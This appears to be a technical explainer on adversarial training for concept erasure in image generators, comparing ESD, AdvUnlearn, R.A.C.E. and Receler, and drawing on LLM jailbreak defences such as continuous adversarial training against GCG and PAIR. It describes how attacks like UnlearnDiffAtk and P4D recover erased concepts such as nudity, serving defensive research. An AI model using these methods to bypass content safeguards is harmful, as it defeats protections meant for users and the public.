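# Designing the training-time attack for robust concept erasure in image generators

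## How concepts are erased and why an attack is added to training

Concept erasure methods change the weights of a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a type of object or nudity. They either fine-tune the model (a short further round of training with a narrow goal) or calculate new weights directly. An erased model can often still produce the concept if someone finds the right input. Robust concept erasure tries to prevent this during fine-tuning. Before each change to the weights, an inner attack searches for an input that brings the concept back, and the outer update then trains the model against that input.

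*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that the robust versions described below build on. The paper compares ESD with two older ways to prevent unsafe images. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, was first released with a filter that blocks such images, but anyone who downloads the code can switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. ESD needs 1,000 gradient updates and no training images.

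Some newer methods avoid fine-tuning by solving for new weights in a single calculation or by steering the model while it generates. According to *TEA* (2026), these training-free methods are still vulnerable to adversarial prompts, while fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and is liable to degrade images unrelated to the erased concept. An inner attack only makes sense with fine-tuning, and it tends to increase both the compute and the degradation.

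### From a prompt to an image

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from August 2022, but some newer studies include other models. For example, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on several variants of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, a newer generator with a different design. Results on version 1.4 may not carry over to these models.

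1. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fills up the sequence to 77 places.
2. A lookup table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token, the token embedding. At this stage "church" has the same vector in every prompt.
3. The text encoder, taken from OpenAI's image-and-caption model CLIP, processes the whole sequence. Its output is the text embedding c, again 77 vectors of 768 numbers, but now the vector at each place also depends on the words before it.
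4. The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, receives a block of random numbers (64 × 64 × 4), a timestep t that indicates how noisy the block is, and the text embedding c. It predicts the noise. A scheduler subtracts part of that noise, and the cycle repeats, typically for a few dozen steps.
5. A decoder turns the cleaned block, the latent, into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

The text enters step 4 through cross-attention layers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which each of these layers computes a query for every location in the latent, compares it with keys computed from the text embedding, and gives that location a weighted mix of values computed from the same embedding.

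The denoiser learns from captioned images. The training program encodes an image as a latent, adds random noise n at a random timestep t to get zₜ, and asks the denoiser Φ to recover the noise:

```
denoising loss = average over images, n and t of ‖ n − Φ(zₜ, t, c) ‖²
```

The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, training for version 1.4 also dropped the text for 10% of examples, so the same network can predict noise without a prompt, written here as ∅. Generation then uses a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The model predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

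```
guided prediction = Φ(zₜ, t, ∅) + w · [ Φ(zₜ, t, c) − Φ(zₜ, t, ∅) ],   with w > 1
```

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image, and a larger w pulls harder.

### The erasure loss

ESD runs that trick backwards. Write Φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original denoiser, Φ for the copy under training, and cₑ for the text embedding of the concept to erase, for example "nudity". The loss is

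```
ESD loss = ‖ Φ(zₜ, t, cₑ) − ( Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ Φ₀(zₜ, t, cₑ) − Φ₀(zₜ, t, ∅) ] ) ‖²
```

The fixed target, in round brackets, is the original model's prediction without a prompt minus η times the direction in which the concept shifts that prediction. Training moves Φ(zₜ, t, cₑ), the edited model's prediction when given the concept, toward this target.

The guidance strength η sets how far past neutral the target lies. Suppose that for one number in the latent the original model predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the concept. With η = 0 the target is 0.2, so the edited model learns to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. With η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is as far from neutral as the concept's prediction but on the opposite side, and with η = 2 it is −0.4. Gandikota and colleagues derive this formula by requiring the new model to generate an image x with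 probability proportional to P₀(x) / P₀(cₑ | x)^η, so that an image becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule gives the target above, because a diffusion model's noise prediction can be used in place of that gradient.

The program generates a partly denoised latent with the model under training, so it needs no photographs or paintings. It then runs the frozen model on the latent twice, combines the two predictions into the target, and takes a gradient step. The designer must also choose which weights to tune. Gandikota and colleagues found that tuning only the cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles. Tuning the remaining U-Net layers removed the visual concept more globally, which suits erasing nudity, since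 a prompt can lead to it without any explicit word.

### Why the concept comes back

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues formally state the goal of erasure as keeping the probability of an undesired image below a small tolerance for every prompt related to the concept. The ESD loss, however, measures the model at only one text embedding, cₑ. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and the loss does not directly constrain the model at any other embedding. Fine-tuning does affect nearby embeddings, since the same weights process them, but nothing forces the effect to reach every input that used to lead to the same images. The denoiser may well keep most of its ability to draw the concept and mainly lose the link between one phrase and the concept.

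In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effect of erasure spreads to related words. They erased "nudity" with ESD and compared the noise predictions of the original and edited models for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but only a little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The test covered only five words and one concept, but their robustness results also suggest that the effect is limited. They measured robustness by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts that still yield the erased concept according to an image classifier, so lower is better. With no attack, 20.42% of the test prompts produced nudity in the ESD model. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, a test attack that optimises a few extra tokens in front of the prompt, the figure rose to 76.05%.

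*M-ErasureBench* (2025) found a similar jump with its own measure, the rate at which a model reproduces the erased concept. Adversarial prompts raised this rate from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE, a method that calculates its new weights directly. The rate for Receler, which uses adversarial training, barely changed, going from 15.0% to 14.8%.

### Training against an attacker

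Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one min-max problem:

```
minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the classification loss. The set S defines the threat model by listing every perturbation δ that the attacker may use, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation in S makes the network misclassify the data in question. This guarantee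 covers only perturbations in S, and training can only approximate it, because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximization with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves the result back into the allowed set S if it has left. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. From this they argued that PGD finds about as strong an attack as any method that relies on gradients. The outer step then trains on the perturbed image as if it were ordinary data.

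Concept erasure does not fit this scheme exactly, because an attacker who wants nudity from an image generator has a more specific aim than making the defender's loss large. In the numerical example above, the edited model's target was −0.1 and the original model's prediction for the concept was 0.5, so the attacker needs a prediction near 0.5. Maximising the ESD loss could instead lead to any prediction far from −0.1, including −5, which would probably produce garbage.

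Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore gave the two sides different losses. Their method, AdvUnlearn, is a two-level problem:

```
defender:  minimise over θ   ESD loss at c*  +  γ · retain loss
attacker:  c* = the allowed input c′ that minimises ‖ Φ(zₜ, t, c′) − Φ₀(zₜ, t, cₑ) ‖²
```

The attacker looks for an input c′ that makes the edited model predict what the original model predicted for the concept. Other defences give the attacker a different loss. The retain loss is the squared distance between the edited and original models' predictions for harmless retain prompts of the form "a photo of [object]". Its weight γ is 0.3 for nudity.

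AdvUnlearn solves the problem by alternating between the two levels:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    # inner attack: the weights θ stay fixed
    δ ← random starting vector, placed before the concept prompt
    repeat 30 times:
        δ ← δ − (step size) · gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to δ

    # outer update: δ stays fixed
    draw 5 retain prompts
    loss ← ESD loss at the attacked prompt + γ · retain loss
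    θ ← θ − (learning rate) · gradient of loss with respect to θ
```

Each pass computes a new attack against the current weights, so a perturbation that worked early in training does not have to work later. The ESD loss uses the concept's embedding twice, in the edited model's prediction and in the target, so the designer must also choose where to insert the attack. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) puts the attacked embedding only in the prediction and computes the target from the ordinary concept. Compared with substituting the attacked embedding directly into the erasure loss, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on I2P nudity prompts from 0.08 to 0.05 and improved image quality. One plausible reason is that the perturbation is tuned to the edited model. The frozen original may map the same input to a different concept, and a target computed from that input would steer the edited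 model away from the wrong concept.

### What the attack bought and what it cost

A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) just because erasure has damaged it. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of only 2.11% for nudity with EraseDiff, another erasure method, but the edited model drew nearly the same picture whatever the prompt. Studies therefore report two other numbers alongside ASR.

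The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. A standard image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets of features differ in average and spread. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in real images, and mean 7 and standard deviation 4 in generated ones, FID is (7 − 5)² + (4 − 3)² = 5. Identical statistics give 0, so lower is better. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 16.70, while EraseDiff's model scored 233.31.

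CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so higher is better. For example, an image vector (0.6, 0.8) and a text vector (1, 0) give 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report 0.311 for the original model, while Kim and colleagues report values around 0.74 for their erased models, which suggests that the two teams scale the score differently. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within one paper.

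Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several configurations. They measured attack success rate (ASR) with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises a different loss from the training attack, and computed FID on 10,000 images generated from everyday captions.

| Method | Part that training changes | Inner attack | Retain prompts | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
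| ESD | U-Net | no | no | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attack | U-Net | yes | no | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | yes | yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | no | no | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | yes | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the attack to ESD cut the ASR by about 30 points and raised FID by 8.3, a visible loss of quality on harmless prompts. Retain prompts recovered 6.6 of those 8.3 points but gave back 21 of the 30 points of robustness. On the U-Net, then, the full method improved on plain ESD by only 8.45 points of ASR. (The 43.48% needs a little care. The other rates correspond to whole numbers out of 142, the count of I2P nudity prompts that Kim and colleagues also use, and 43.48% does not, so that run may have used a slightly different set. A gap of 30 points is too large for this to explain.)

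Moving AdvUnlearn's training from the U-Net to the text encoder lowered the ASR to 21.13% and slightly improved FID. Zhang and colleagues had expected the text encoder to suit the task because it has fewer parameters and converges faster, and because earlier research had found that it controls much of the image content. However, the CLIP score fell to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the original model, so the images follow their prompts somewhat less closely. Since the U-Net keeps its original weights, anyone who can restore the original text encoder can also restore the concept.

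It is hard to tell how much of the 21.13% ASR comes from the attack. Plain ESD on the text encoder, without the attack, reached an even lower ASR of 3.52%, but with a poor FID of 59.10. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for text-encoder training with retain prompts but without the attack, which would be the informative comparison. Their U-Net results isolate the attack's effect much better.

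The retain prompts matter about as much as the attack. AdvUnlearn draws them from 243 prompts built on the object names in COCO, a standard image dataset, after a language model has removed any that might lead to nudity. Without that filter, the ASR rose from 21.13% to 38.03%. Object names from ImageNet, another image collection, gave 45.07% with the filter and 51.41% without it. A retain prompt related to the concept trains the model to keep part of what the outer update is removing. The weight γ sets the balance between erasing the concept and preserving other content. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%.

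AdvUnlearn did better on other concepts. Under attack, the Van Gogh style came back in 2% of cases with AdvUnlearn and 36% with ESD, and churches came back in 6% and 60%. AdvUnlearn also had a better FID than ESD for both concepts. Its text encoder also worked when swapped into related models. It lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a customised model further from the original.

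The inner attack is also slow. With 30 attack steps, one training iteration of AdvUnlearn on the text encoder took 78.57 seconds on a single graphics card, so 1,000 iterations take almost 22 hours. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff across existing methods, where an attack that uses more samples finds inputs closer to the real concept and leads to more complete erasure, but needs more computation.

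## Choosing what the attack may change

The designer first has to choose which inputs the inner attack will search. The attack can change the tokens, the token embeddings or the text embedding, and this choice determines what the outer update trains against and how long each search takes.

### Three search spaces

The smallest space contains only prompts that someone could type. The attack edits a prompt by swapping, adding or removing tokens, using CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Designers usually limit the ℓ0 norm ‖c′ − c‖₀, which is the number of places at which the edited prompt c′ differs from the original c. If each word is one token, the limit ‖c′ − c‖₀ ≤ 1 allows a change from "a photo of a church" to "a photo of a chapel" but not to "a picture of a chapel".

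An attack on token embeddings works one step later, replacing a vector from the lookup table with any other 768 numbers. The table has only 49,408 rows, so almost none of these vectors correspond to a token, but the text encoder processes them in the same way. The attack's search space includes every prompt, because each prompt is a sequence of rows from the table.

An attack on the text embedding changes the encoder's output c directly and can reach values that the encoder never produces. For example, the first of the 77 vectors is the same for every prompt, because the first position always holds the start marker and no words come before it. The attack can still change this vector.

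| Search space | What the attacker chooses | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | A prompt | Anyone with a text box, including users of an online service |
| Token embeddings | One or more vectors of 768 numbers | Someone who runs the model, or uses software that loads custom embeddings |
| Text embeddings | Up to 59,136 numbers | Someone who runs the denoiser and can pass inputs straight to it |

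As Kim and colleagues point out, services such as Midjourney mostly take text prompts, so their users can only choose tokens. Finding an effective prompt may still require the model's weights. UnlearnDiffAtk, for instance, uses gradients from the erased model, but it produces ordinary text that other people can copy. Someone who has the weights can choose embeddings directly, and can also fine-tune the model on new pictures of the concept, which defences against perturbed inputs are not designed to stop.

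The choice also depends on which weights the outer update changes. AdvUnlearn's main version trains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged, so an attacker who can supply any text embedding can still use the one that the original encoder produced for "nudity". Token embeddings pass through the encoder, so training it can affect attacks that change them.

### The cost of searching through tokens

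Training against prompts is the obvious plan if most attackers type prompts, but it is difficult because there are so many to search. When Zhang and colleagues test for nudity, they let UnlearnDiffAtk put five tokens in front of the concept's prompt. There are 49,408⁵, or about 2.9 × 10²³, ways to choose those tokens, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about nine million years to try them all.

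Gradients help less with discrete prompts than with images. The gradient of the attacker's loss gives a direction in which to move a token's vector, but there is usually no token a small step away in that direction. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, attacks on discrete prompts therefore use other strategies, such as genetic algorithms, or they optimise token embeddings and then project the result onto real tokens. Projection changes the optimised vectors, so the resulting prompt can be much weaker than the embeddings it came from.

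Research on language models suggests how much computation a discrete attack would need. A common method there, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends a suffix to a prompt and swaps its tokens one at a time to make the model write something harmful. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of adversarial training. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example. An attack on the token embeddings needed 10 of each, so the discrete attack used about 128 times as many passes. If a discrete attack slowed AdvUnlearn's iterations by the same factor, each would take almost three hours instead of 79 seconds, and the whole training would take nearly four months.

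### The relaxation argument

Designers therefore relax the problem, which means that they replace a discrete search with a continuous one that contains it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Every prompt is a point in embedding space.
2. A model that withstands every point in embedding space therefore withstands every prompt.
3. Training against a continuous attack makes the model withstand every point in embedding space.

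The lookup table makes the first premise true, and the second follows from it. The third is false for any practical attack. Each inner attack starts near the concept, either stays inside a ball of radius ε or takes a limited number of small steps, and finds only one point. Zhang and colleagues also found that a learned-embedding attack beat every text-based attack they tried on AdvUnlearn, so the model does not withstand attacks from the whole space. The argument can still work if the region the attack covers contains the prompts that matter.

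A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose token embeddings had only two numbers, with "nudity" at (0, 0), "naked" at (1.2, 0), "nude" at (0.9, 0.9) and "tree" at (4, 3). Suppose also that the original model draws nudity at every point within 2 of the origin, which includes the first three words. The designer trains against all perturbations of "nudity" up to ε = 0.5.

No other word lies within 0.5 of the origin. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible worst-case training loss by drawing nothing objectionable inside that small circle, while still drawing nudity everywhere between it and the large one. The words "naked" and "nude" would then work as well as before.

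Rounding to the nearest token does not help either. If the attack returns the point (0.3, 0.4), its distance is 0.5 to "nudity", 0.78 to "nude" and 0.98 to "naked", so it rounds back to "nudity", where the attack started. In general, when the closest other token is more than 2ε from the original, every point in the ball rounds back to the original. A radius of 1.3 would include both synonyms, but a larger ball in a real model may also include harmless words.

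Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the balls around them are probably just as empty. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two vectors of equal length lie within 10% of that length of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, so they are nearly identical. *MixAT* (2025), another method for language models, likewise reports that perturbed embeddings generally match no tokens.

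This does not settle whether continuous training works in practice, because each change to the weights also affects inputs outside the ball. Li and colleagues found that this effect was limited for plain ESD, so the question is how much further the effect extends when training includes an attack.

### R.A.C.E.: a small change to the whole text embedding

Kim and colleagues begin with a model that ESD has already erased and train it further. The perturbation δ has the same shape as the text embedding c:

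```
start from a model erased with ESD
repeat 3,000 times (2,000 for objects):
    draw noise n and a timestep t
    zₜ ← denoise n as far as timestep t, with the concept c as the prompt
    δ ← random numbers between −ε and ε

    # inner attack: the weights θ stay fixed
    repeat 10 times:
        g ← gradient of ‖ n − Φ(zₜ, t, c + δ) ‖² with respect to δ
        δ ← δ − α · sign(g)
        move every number in δ back into the range from −ε to ε

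    # outer update: δ stays fixed
    θ ← θ − (learning rate) · gradient of the erasure loss with c + δ as input
```

The squared distance is the ordinary denoising loss. The attack lowers it by searching for a text embedding that makes the erased model again predict the noise in a picture made for the concept.

The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every number in δ moves by the same amount, α, regardless of the gradient's size. Kim and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025. If one number in δ is at 0.09 and its gradient is negative, the step takes it to 0.115 and the last line of the loop returns it to 0.1. Moving from −0.1 to 0.1 takes eight steps, so ten steps are enough to reach any corner of the allowed set.

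This is an ℓ∞ limit, which bounds the largest change to any single number, so all 59,136 numbers may change at once, each by a little. An ℓ0 limit on tokens would instead bound how many tokens change. Replacing one word changes a single token embedding, usually by a lot, and the encoder then spreads the change to that token's position and every later one. The text embeddings of "nudity" and "erotic" may therefore differ by more than ε at many positions, and the ball around the first would then leave out the second.

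### AdvUnlearn: a learned vector in front of the prompt

AdvUnlearn's 30-step inner attack learns a token embedding, which the text encoder processes as if it were an extra word in front of the concept prompt. At each step, the attack backpropagates its loss through the U-Net and the text encoder to that embedding, then updates the embedding with a step size of 0.001 to reduce the loss.

Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's allowed set slightly differently in their mathematics, as ‖c′ − cₑ‖₀ ≤ ε, a limit on the number of altered tokens. They mention a continuous perturbation of the token embeddings as an alternative, and their algorithm uses it. The algorithm never picks an entry from the vocabulary or rounds the vector to one. The attack changes only a limited number of positions, as an ℓ0 limit would require, but the vector it puts there can take any value. The algorithm also has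 no counterpart to the last line of R.A.C.E.'s inner loop, so only the size and number of the steps limit how far the vector can move.

AdvUnlearn trains against inputs that almost certainly match no prompt, although its ℓ0 constraint, taken literally, implies real prompts with a few words changed. Any protection against real prompts therefore has to come from generalisation.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to insert the learned vector when erasing nudity. "Replace" uses the learned vector instead of the concept prompt. "Add" sums the learned vector and the concept's token embedding. "Prefix" is the default described above.

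| Placement | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 36.63% | 19.39 | 0.298 |
| Add | 45.07% | 19.60 | 0.299 |
| Prefix | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The paper does not explain the ranking, but there are plausible reasons for it. A prefix vector can alter the encoding of every later word, including the concept's name. The prefix also leaves that name in the prompt, so each outer update trains the model on the name together with the attack. With "replace", the name is missing from the attacked prompt, so the model may get less practice at ignoring it.

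The test may also favour prefix training, because UnlearnDiffAtk puts its own tokens in front of the prompt, which is the same kind of change used in that training. An attack that altered words in the middle of the prompt might produce a different ranking.

The prefix model also has the lowest CLIP score, so its robustness came with some loss of agreement between prompts and images. With the retain weight γ raised to 0.7, the prefix method had the same ASR as "replace" at the default weight and nearly the same CLIP score. The two placements may therefore offer about the same tradeoff, with the default weight putting them at different points along it. "Add" does look worse, since its ASR is more than 8 points higher at a similar CLIP score.

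### Receler and a comparison of the methods

Receler, whose erasure held up against adversarial prompts in M-ErasureBench, trains small adapter layers added to the model. Its inner attack learns continuous prompt embeddings that bring the concept back, and the adapters then learn to suppress the concept for those embeddings too. Kim and colleagues note that Receler's adversarial training is specific to its adapter layers, whereas theirs needs no extra modules.

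*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports results for all three methods under attacks that produce text. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use gradients from the model, and Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm. The figures below are attack success rates for nudity.

| Method | What the training attack changes | No attack | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
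| ESD | – | 14.00% | 75.00% | 26.06% | 80.00% |
| R.A.C.E. | Text embedding | 5.00% | 49.00% | 19.72% | 47.00% |
| AdvUnlearn | Token embedding | 7.75% | 19.72% | 16.90% | 21.13% |
| Receler | Learned prompt embedding | 26.76% | 31.20% | 1.10% | 42.25% |

The table does not show that token embeddings are the best place to attack, because the methods also differ in other ways. AdvUnlearn trains a different part of the model from R.A.C.E. and uses retain prompts, which R.A.C.E. does not. Some of the figures come from the methods' original papers and others from new runs, so test conditions may differ as well. The ranking also changes with the test. Receler is by far the most robust to Ring-A-Bell but is worse than ESD on prompts without any attack. A fair comparison of search spaces would keep the trained weights, the loss and the number of attack steps fixed and change only where δ enters.

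### Evidence from image generators

All three methods train on continuous inputs, so their results against text-based attacks directly test whether the protection carries over. Kim and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Each cell below shows the value for ESD, then the value after R.A.C.E. training.

| Erased concept | ASR under P4D | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 26% → 0% | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
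| Church | 58% → 26% | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Nudity | 75% → 49% | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 84% → 75% | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 89% → 85% | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 |

Robustness to real prompts improved for every concept, although the attack never produced a real prompt. The table has no model that received the same additional updates without an attack, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. In Zhang and colleagues' U-Net results, adding the attack to ESD cut the ASR by about 30 points, which suggests that the attack accounts for much of the improvement.

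The protection was much weaker for violence and illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suspect that the words "violence" and "illegal act" describe the unsafe images poorly. They used CLIP to measure how well each word matched the images the original model generated from the test prompts. The scores were 0.658 for nudity, 0.533 for violence and 0.526 for illegal acts. This fits the two-dimensional example. A ball around a badly chosen word covers the wrong region, and test prompts that describe a fight or a wound without using the word may lie far outside it.

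### Evidence from language models

More studies have examined this question in language models. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on perturbed token embeddings protects a chatbot against harmful requests written in text. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embedding of every token in a harmful request within a ball, using 10 steps to find the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely. The outer update then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Ordinary conversations serve as the retain prompts.

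CAT increased average robustness to text-based attacks for every model trained with it. On Zephyr-7B, the PAIR attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded in 10% of cases after CAT and in 40% after R2D2, even though R2D2 trains on real text. But PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. Fine-tuning Gemma with a variant of the method but without any attack did not improve robustness, so the gains came from the perturbations.

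They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

One failure they describe matches the example of the empty ball. Their training requests were mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The trained models refused requests in that style but often accepted the same requests when they began with "Could you please". The two versions are far apart in embedding space, although they are nearly identical to a person.

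Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two sources of error that explain this pattern. The inner attack can fail to find the worst perturbation around each training prompt, and the training prompts cover only a small part of what people might write. A better inner attack reduces the first error but does little about the second. The researchers trained Llama3-8B and tested it with GCG and with "inpainting", in which a separate language model receives a harmful answer and fills in a prompt that could have led to it. Such prompts read like natural text and tend to work on many models.

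| Training of Llama3-8B | GCG | Inpainting | At least one of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous attack (CAT) | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, no attack | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Continuous attack on generated prompts | 8% | 32% | 36% |

CAT nearly eliminated the success of GCG's optimised suffixes but barely reduced that of natural-sounding prompts. Training on generated prompts without a continuous attack had the opposite weakness, and another text attack still broke that model 88% of the time. Only combining the two methods protected against both kinds of prompt. In these experiments, Hu and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the radius of the perturbation. Removing the radius limit evidently did not make the search reach the natural-sounding prompts.

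*MixAT* reports a similar comparison for Zephyr-7B, measuring the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. Training only on perturbed embeddings left this share at 67.5% to 70%, depending on the version of the CAT model tested, and training only on rephrased requests left it at 77.5%. Using one or the other in each training batch lowered it to 22.5%. The paper's own method adds the continuous perturbation to the rephrased requests, so that the ball is centered on text an attacker might plausibly write, and this lowered the share to 15%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of 40 requests. If so, the last two results differ by only three requests, while the gap between them and the single-attack results is much larger.

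Continuous adversarial training (CAT) also makes models less useful. Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with CAT in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of the model's answers that an automatic judge preferred to a reference model's also fell, from 90.96% to 15.76%. If a model refuses or garbles ordinary requests, part of its robustness comes from that failure, as it does in an image generator that ignores its prompt.

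Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified transformer with linear attention, which has to solve a linear regression problem from N worked examples in its input. The attacker perturbs M of these examples by up to ρ, and training perturbs their embeddings by up to ε. The resulting bound on the model's error under attack has this form:

```
error ≤ constant · (1 + M·ρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)  +  constant
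```

The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings during training provably helps against attacks on the inputs.

However, the theorem assumes continuous input vectors, so it does not cover real tokens. A change of size at most ρ in such an input changes its embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value. If ε is at least σ_max · ρ, the training ball contains every such attack, and the relaxation argument holds. But replacing one word with another moves between two distant rows of the embedding table, and a small ball does not contain that change. A lower upper bound also does not guarantee a lower actual error.

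### How far the evidence carries over

The language model results make it plausible that training on embeddings can protect an image generator from prompts that an optimiser constructs near the concept, as do R.A.C.E.'s results. These results give less reason to expect protection from ordinary descriptions in different words. Concept erasure may be more exposed to this weakness, because the language model studies place balls around many harmful requests (Hu and colleagues used 1,600 generated prompts), whereas R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn build their attack around the name of one concept.

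One remedy is to add more centres, as *MixAT* does with rephrased requests. Kim and colleagues tried a simple version for nudity. They used CLIP to find the three closest words, "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", and erased those as well. P4D's success rate fell from 49% to 42%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's fell only from 47% to 46%, and FID rose from 25.16 to 30.97. Close synonyms probably add little because they lie near the region that the original ball already affects. Indirect descriptions of nudity would be a better test, but they lie closer to harmless prompts about people and paintings, so erasing them could damage more of what the model should keep.

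## Setting the size of the perturbation

Once the designer has chosen which input the attack changes, the next decision is how far the attack may move it. A small budget leaves many routes back to the concept open. A large one makes the outer update suppress inputs that lead to harmless images. Several settings together make up the budget:

- the radius ε, which is the largest change allowed
- the norm, which is the rule for measuring that change
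- the step size and the number of steps, which limit how far the attack can travel
- the number of prompt positions that the attack perturbs
- the number of attack embeddings, meaning separate attacked inputs, that each round of training uses

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* proposes S-GRACE, a method that trains the text encoder. The table compares it with R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn.

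| Setting | R.A.C.E. | AdvUnlearn | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | Text embedding | Token embedding | Token embedding |
| Radius | 0.1 per number | None stated | None stated |
| Step size | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Number of steps | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Perturbed positions | All 77 | One prefix token | A prefix |
| Attack embeddings | 1 per weight update | 1 per weight update | 8 per 50 weight updates |

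### What a radius of 0.1 allows

R.A.C.E.'s ℓ∞ limit caps each number separately. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. If a perturbation changes two numbers by 0.1 each, its ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and its ℓ2 size is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The gap grows with the number of dimensions, because a perturbation that changes d numbers by ε each has an ℓ2 length of ε√d:

```
one position of the text embedding:   0.1 × √768    ≈ 2.8
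all 77 positions:                     0.1 × √59,136 ≈ 24.3
```

Even the random starting point, before any gradient step, typically has a length of about 14.

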